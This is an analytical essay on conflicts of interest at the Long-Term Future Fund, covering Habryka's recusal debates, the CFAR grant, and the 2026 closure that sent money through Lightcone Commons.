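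Larks objected that Open Philanthropy and the LTFF answer to different people. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy individuals, who had considerable influence over it and could presumably see private details, while LTFF donors had to rely on what the fund published. Larks compared this to the difference between a private company and a public one, which has to disclose far more to its shareholders. Larks also trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because it had stopped disclosing most conflicts of interest.

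Habryka replied that he wanted to copy only Open Philanthropy's reluctance to recuse people, and that the LTFF would remain very open about its conflicts. That answers the objection only if the fund keeps publishing detailed reports, which it was already struggling to do. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a January post on the November 2019 grants, Habryka (2020) gave only short explanations because he lacked time, and planned more detailed ones within a few weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) shows that he had still not published them. He blamed the pandemic and said he was cutting back his time on the fund.

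Vollmer doubted the comparison for other reasons. Open Philanthropy made most of its grants outside the effective altruism community, where its staff had fewer friends, and assigned fewer evaluators to each grant. Habryka disagreed. He thought grantmakers form social ties in whatever field they fund, and that EA Funds could also use fewer evaluators. He may be right about social ties, but using fewer evaluators would make the LTFF even more dependent on the evaluator who knew the applicant.

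### A manager's own employer

Habryka argued against recusal from grants to friends, housemates and collaborators. He did not argue that managers should vote on grants to their own employers, and he cited CEA's draft policy, which required recusal in such cases, without objecting to it. His 2020 position is therefore compatible with excluding him from any decision on LessWrong or CFAR.

His arguments are also weaker when the applicant is a manager's employer. A rule against voting on friends' projects might discourage managers from getting to know promising people, but a rule about employers affects only the few organisations where managers work. Managers also have more at stake when the applicant pays their salary or supports their project than when the applicant is a friend. The argument about expertise still has some force. Habryka worked one floor from CFAR's offices and had talked to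 its staff about their plans, so he probably knew things that his colleagues did not. But he could have told them what he knew without recommending the grant.

Habryka's write-up of the 2019 CFAR grant only partly reflects the safeguards he preferred. He disclosed his tie to CFAR, though only in an edit. The write-up does not mention any outside referee, while his write-up for MIRI in the same report listed other funders and advisers who supported it. He may have consulted people about CFAR without saying so.

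In the *Long-Term Future Fund* comments, Habryka described how each manager first scored the applications from −5 to +5, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. After discussion, almost every grant had at least two relatively strong supporters. The managers then switched to a method that let each of them allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the choice. The CFAR grant was about 16% of the recommended total, so Habryka could nearly have funded it alone. However, each method's list included only one grant that the other's did not, so another manager probably also strongly supported the CFAR grant.

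*EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025), a later set of rules for the Forum, also treats employers as a special case. It allows moderators with a conflict to provide input on an incident, but classes ties to an employer or a romantic partner as major conflicts.

### Outside review and its costs

On the day he posted the draft, Habryka raised the idea of a small outside board to supervise the fund's decisions on conflicts and settle difficult cases, jobs that otherwise fell to CEA staff. Gooen thought a board might help, but that respected people could be uncomfortable if the fund expected them to make a lax policy look respectable. Gooen preferred to expand the resources for assessing grants until the fund could adopt stricter rules.

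Anonymous_Poster wanted a board mainly to protect privacy. The draft would have made some past sexual relationships public if the manager still voted, which could embarrass applicants or deter them from applying. A board could instead decide in private whether the manager had to withdraw. Anonymous_Poster later suggested that CEA's trustees could do this alongside their existing oversight.

By then Habryka had become less enthusiastic about a board. He argued that it would have even less time than the managers, and that dysfunctional organisations often have many boards that spread responsibility until nobody has anything at stake. HowieL, another commenter, replied that a board could be useful with very little time, because its job would be to prevent huge errors, not to perfect every decision. HowieL also thought that organisations without market discipline sometimes need an extra layer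 of oversight. The point about time seems right for a case like Habryka's, since a board would need only minutes to decide whether someone who runs LessWrong should vote on its funding.

Hamish Hobbs proposed a less time-consuming arrangement on 12 February. Managers would report any tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced them to a third party, such as someone at CEA. The third party would choose a response, which could be recusal, disclosure, a second opinion or nothing, and keep a private record in case anyone raised concerns later. Hobbs expected this to take one exchange of emails, and said that the Australian public service used a similar system. The benchmark was a "pub test" of whether the customers of an average pub would find the process legitimate or fishy.

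This test measures public trust, which Hobbs thought people neglected when they focused only on preventing biased decisions. Because it doesn't measure bias directly, a fair process can fail it and a charming but biased grantmaker might pass. Habryka's part in the CFAR grant would probably have failed, since few people in a pub would expect someone to write the case for a grant to their own employer, even a nominal one. The January 2022 rules resemble Hobbs's proposal in having managers report conflicts to the fund's chair, but the chair sat on the committee and was not an outsider.

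Since the draft kept most recusals private, MichaelStJules suggested letting applicants ask a particular manager to recuse themselves, so that the applicant's relationship with that manager would not become public. Habryka said that grantees could already do this when they saw the final write-up, and could ask the managers to vote again without that person.

### What would count as evidence of bias

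Neither side in the 2020 discussion presented data. The critics relied on general doubts about people's ability to judge their friends, and on comparisons with courts and public services. Habryka relied on his experience of recusal. He also said that romantic relationships were involved in more than half of the abuses of power he had seen arise from specific conflicts of interest, and that vaguely worded policies had failed to address these cases. Most of the cases were partly confidential, so he offered to discuss them only in private.

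Outsiders could not check whether the fund approved applicants its managers knew more often than others, because it did not publish rejections or the names of applicants. Habryka admitted that this left "a significant number of decisions without accountability". MichaelStJules suggested publishing the names of all applicants, with reasons for a rejection only if the applicant agreed. A higher approval rate for applicants the managers knew would not by itself show favouritism, because the managers might also know many of the best people in the field or lack the time to vet strangers.

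Comparing the results of grants could test for favoritism without data on rejections. If managers accepted weaker projects from friends, the least promising grants to friends should turn out worse than the least promising grants to strangers. A comparison of averages could hide this, since a few outstanding friends would raise the average for their group. Someone would also have to assess the results independently. In 2019, Habryka expected to review past grants mainly when grantees applied again, which would miss many who had given up. A June 2021 forum post, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, looked at results, and ratings of this kind could be sorted by whether a manager had known the grantee.

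The fund could have run a more direct test with its own spreadsheet, which held both the managers' scores and their notes on ties to applicants. Where a manager with a tie had still voted, the fund could have compared that score with the scores of colleagues who had no tie. If the managers with ties consistently gave higher scores, either they were biased or they knew something their colleagues did not, and the later results of those grants would help to show which.

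## The 2026 closure and the money sent through Lightcone Commons

The LTFF still held about $3.7 million when its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. They planned to distribute much of this through Lightcone Commons, a Lightcone-run funding platform that Habryka had launched the month before. Lightcone would pass the money on to other projects rather than receive it as a grant, but the plan gave Habryka's organisation a more direct role in spending the fund's money than any earlier arrangement on record.

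### Why the managers closed the fund

The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. That is at least 275 more grants than appear in the Longterm Wiki's copy of the grants database. The copy may be out of date, or some of the missing grantees may have asked for privacy.

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others were funding AI safety when the LTFF started, but by 2026 several grantmakers had large programmes for the same kinds of work. He and the other managers also had projects that seemed more valuable than continuing the fund, and he gave Lightcone Commons as an example.

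Another reason was legal. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA. Parikh had started to limit the fund to considering grants that CEA could easily handle.

Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep enough knowledge of the field. The LTFF had therefore relied mainly on part-time grantmakers whose main work was running organisations or doing research. This has clear advantages, but it also makes conflicts of interest like Habryka's likely.

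The managers could have handed the fund to a new team, but Parikh thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned.

### How the managers divided the balance

About $2.8 million, three quarters of the balance, was for existing LTFF applications and other projects aimed at improving the long-term future. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at EA Funds.

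It is less clear how much of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons. According to one paragraph of the announcement, the managers would distribute their share "primarily" through the platform's first round, but that paragraph is probably left over from a draft, because it still contains a placeholder for the new fund's name. Elsewhere, Parikh named two routes, the fund's normal process and Lightcone Commons, but did not say how much would go through each. Habryka wrote in the launch post for Lightcone Commons that he expected about $2 million from the LTFF, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the normal process.

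The balance could also still grow. Giving What We Can, which recommends charitable funds to donors, said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it would keep sending the LTFF part of any money that its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks received before October 2026. The LTFF's managers intended to allocate their final balance late that year.

### How Lightcone Commons allocates money

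The platform uses the S-Process, an algorithm developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator ranks projects by priority and specifies how much each project should receive before money goes to the next. Funders can make their own lists of projects, rank the evaluators and let those they trust most direct part of their budgets, or do both.

When several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one funder is giving $2 million in the round and another $6 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. The first pays $25,000 and the second $75,000. If the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000, it pays the extra $50,000 alone.

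This could make the LTFF's money go further. The tentative commitments that Habryka listed for the first round total about $24 million, so the LTFF would pay about 8% of the cost of a project that every funder wanted. Few projects are likely to attract every funder, but sharing costs with even one large funder would leave the LTFF more to spend elsewhere. Lightcone Commons can also support individuals, for-profits and organisations outside the US, and it had imported almost all LTFF applications whose applicants allowed it. These are good reasons to use the platform regardless of who runs it.

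Unlike the LTFF's managers in 2019, funders and evaluators cannot veto one another's grants. A funder who suspects an evaluator of bias can argue against the recommendation and stop following that evaluator, but other funders can still pay for the project.

### What the fee waiver covers

Funders normally pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to Lightcone as a platform fee and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Lightcone waived both fees for the LTFF, and Parikh said this was to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. If all $2.8 million had gone through the platform at the standard rates, the fees would have been $140,000, with $84,000 for Lightcone and $56,000 for evaluators. On the $2 million that Habryka expected, they would have been $100,000. Both totals are upper limits, because Lightcone offers lower rates to funders who distribute large amounts.

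The platform fee would have been useful income for Lightcone. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Lightcone said that political or institutional constraints had led many of its past institutional funders to stop supporting it or give much less, and that it relied on private donors. The LTFF's managers would have been sending some of their donors' money to a colleague's organisation while it was seeking funding.

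The evaluator fee created a separate conflict. Habryka and Parikh were both LTFF managers and evaluators in the first round, so either could have earned 2% of any LTFF money given on his recommendation. The waiver removed that incentive too. Habryka had suggested in the launch post that a funder using its own staff as evaluators might skip the fee, so this part of the waiver was close to what the platform would have offered other funders. Both men could still earn fees when other funders followed their recommendations.

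One forum commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement called the waiver a good move, but argued that a conflict of interest is "about more than admin fees". The commenter worried more about bias in who receives the money, and expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as people recognised it.

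The sums involved support this objection. If favouritism affected a tenth of a $2 million contribution, it would misdirect $200,000, twice the standard fees on the whole contribution. The waiver does not prevent this, and Parikh's announcement does not mention disclosure or recusal for the money going through Lightcone Commons.

### Choosing the platform and supporting its launch

Parikh wrote that the managers had discussed what to do with the balance, but did not say whether Habryka took part in choosing his own platform. EA Funds' 2022 policy applied to grant decisions, and it is unclear whether it also applied to choosing a platform to distribute the grants.

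The waiver also left Lightcone with less direct benefits. The LTFF supplied applications, which a new platform needs, and its participation as an established fund could help persuade other funders to join.

The LTFF's money could have affected whether the largest donor took part. Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. The other tentative commitments came to about $14.3 million with the LTFF and $12.3 million without it, so if everyone else paid, Tallinn's condition would be met without the LTFF. But if the anonymous donor, who was expected to give $3 million, had withdrawn, the total would have been $11.3 million with the LTFF and $9.3 million without it. At the standard rate, Lightcone's fee on Tallinn's $10 million would be $300,000, far more than it gave up by waiving the LTFF's fees. Nobody has suggested that this influenced the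 managers.

### The argument from donors' trust

Parikh's main argument for the arrangement was that donors had trusted the fund's managers to spend their money well. Habryka, Parikh and possibly other LTFF staff would take part in the first round, so people the donors had trusted would still make some of the decisions. Habryka's participation was therefore part of the justification as well as a source of conflicts of interest.

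This is a reasonable argument for letting the managers spend the balance themselves, since Habryka's roles at the LTFF and Lightcone were both public. It is weaker as a case for using Lightcone Commons, because the managers could have exercised the same judgement through the fund's normal process. The platform also had evaluators from outside the LTFF, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The more the LTFF followed these outside evaluators, the less its donors' money would depend on the managers the donors had trusted. Parikh did not say how the fund would divide its contribution among evaluators.

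Habryka also had influence beyond his own list of projects. He personally selected the evaluators unless a funder brought in its own. Lightcone Commons staff gave every application several ratings from one to five stars before the evaluators saw it. A commenter on the launch post asked whether staff's personal criteria would significantly affect where money went. Evaluators did not have to follow the ratings, but with thousands of applications expected, many would probably use them to decide what to read.

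Other participants could check for favouritism to some extent, because by default every funder and evaluator on the platform can see each evaluator's list. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a first-round evaluator, thought that people could game the S-Process somewhat, but only in obvious ways. This is more convincing for tactical tricks, such as ranking a project low in the hope that others will pay for it, than for favouritism. An evaluator who sincerely overrates a friend's project produces a list that looks normal, and colleagues will discount it only if they know about the friendship.

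### The first round and the platform's conflict rules

Habryka planned to announce the first round's recommendations by 23 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its website that the grants were decided and linked to a report on what the round had funded. That report is the natural place to check which projects received money and how much the LTFF contributed. Habryka's figure of $2 million was only a July forecast, and funders could change their budgets or withdraw until the round ended.

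LTFF donors may not be able to trace every decision. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants that funders can choose whether to publish their grants and evaluators whether to publish their lists. Someone checking for bias would need the grants, the lists, and the evaluators' ties to the recipients.

Habryka's launch post covers fees, privacy and fraud checks in detail, but it gives no rule for evaluators with ties to an applicant and does not exclude Lightcone's own projects. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, including one that has not applied, so under the post's terms LessWrong or Lighthaven could receive money through the platform, even on Habryka's recommendation. No source shows that LTFF money reached either of them this way, and Lightcone may have internal rules against it.

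The S-Process can work with stricter conflict-of-interest rules. In at least one earlier round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start. They could answer questions about an organisation they had ties to, but they otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. This did limited harm to the organisation, because other evaluators could still support it without a majority vote. In 2020, Habryka objected that recusal could leave a good grant without an advocate. That objection is weaker for Lightcone Commons, because it has more evaluators than the LTFF had managers and each can direct money independently.

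### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund is less closely connected to Lightcone. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and Parikh advises the fund. It mainly supports early work on technical AI safety and AI governance. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, and the fund has a full-time team instead of the LTFF's part-time managers.

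A full-time manager is less likely to be running another organisation that needs money, so conflicts like Habryka's should be rarer, but other ties will remain. For example, Lundin co-founded Impact Academy, now called SteadRise, and an application from it would raise the question of who should assess it.

In the launch post, EA Funds promised to list the fund's public grants in its database and to publish regular reports, initially every quarter, that explain representative grants. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the reports' totals. The post has no conflict-of-interest policy. If EA Funds' 2022 rules still apply, even detailed reports might leave out managers' conflicts and recusals.

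Giving What We Can decided it could not rely on its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to judge the new fund, because the team and scope had changed. EA Funds has agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to assess.
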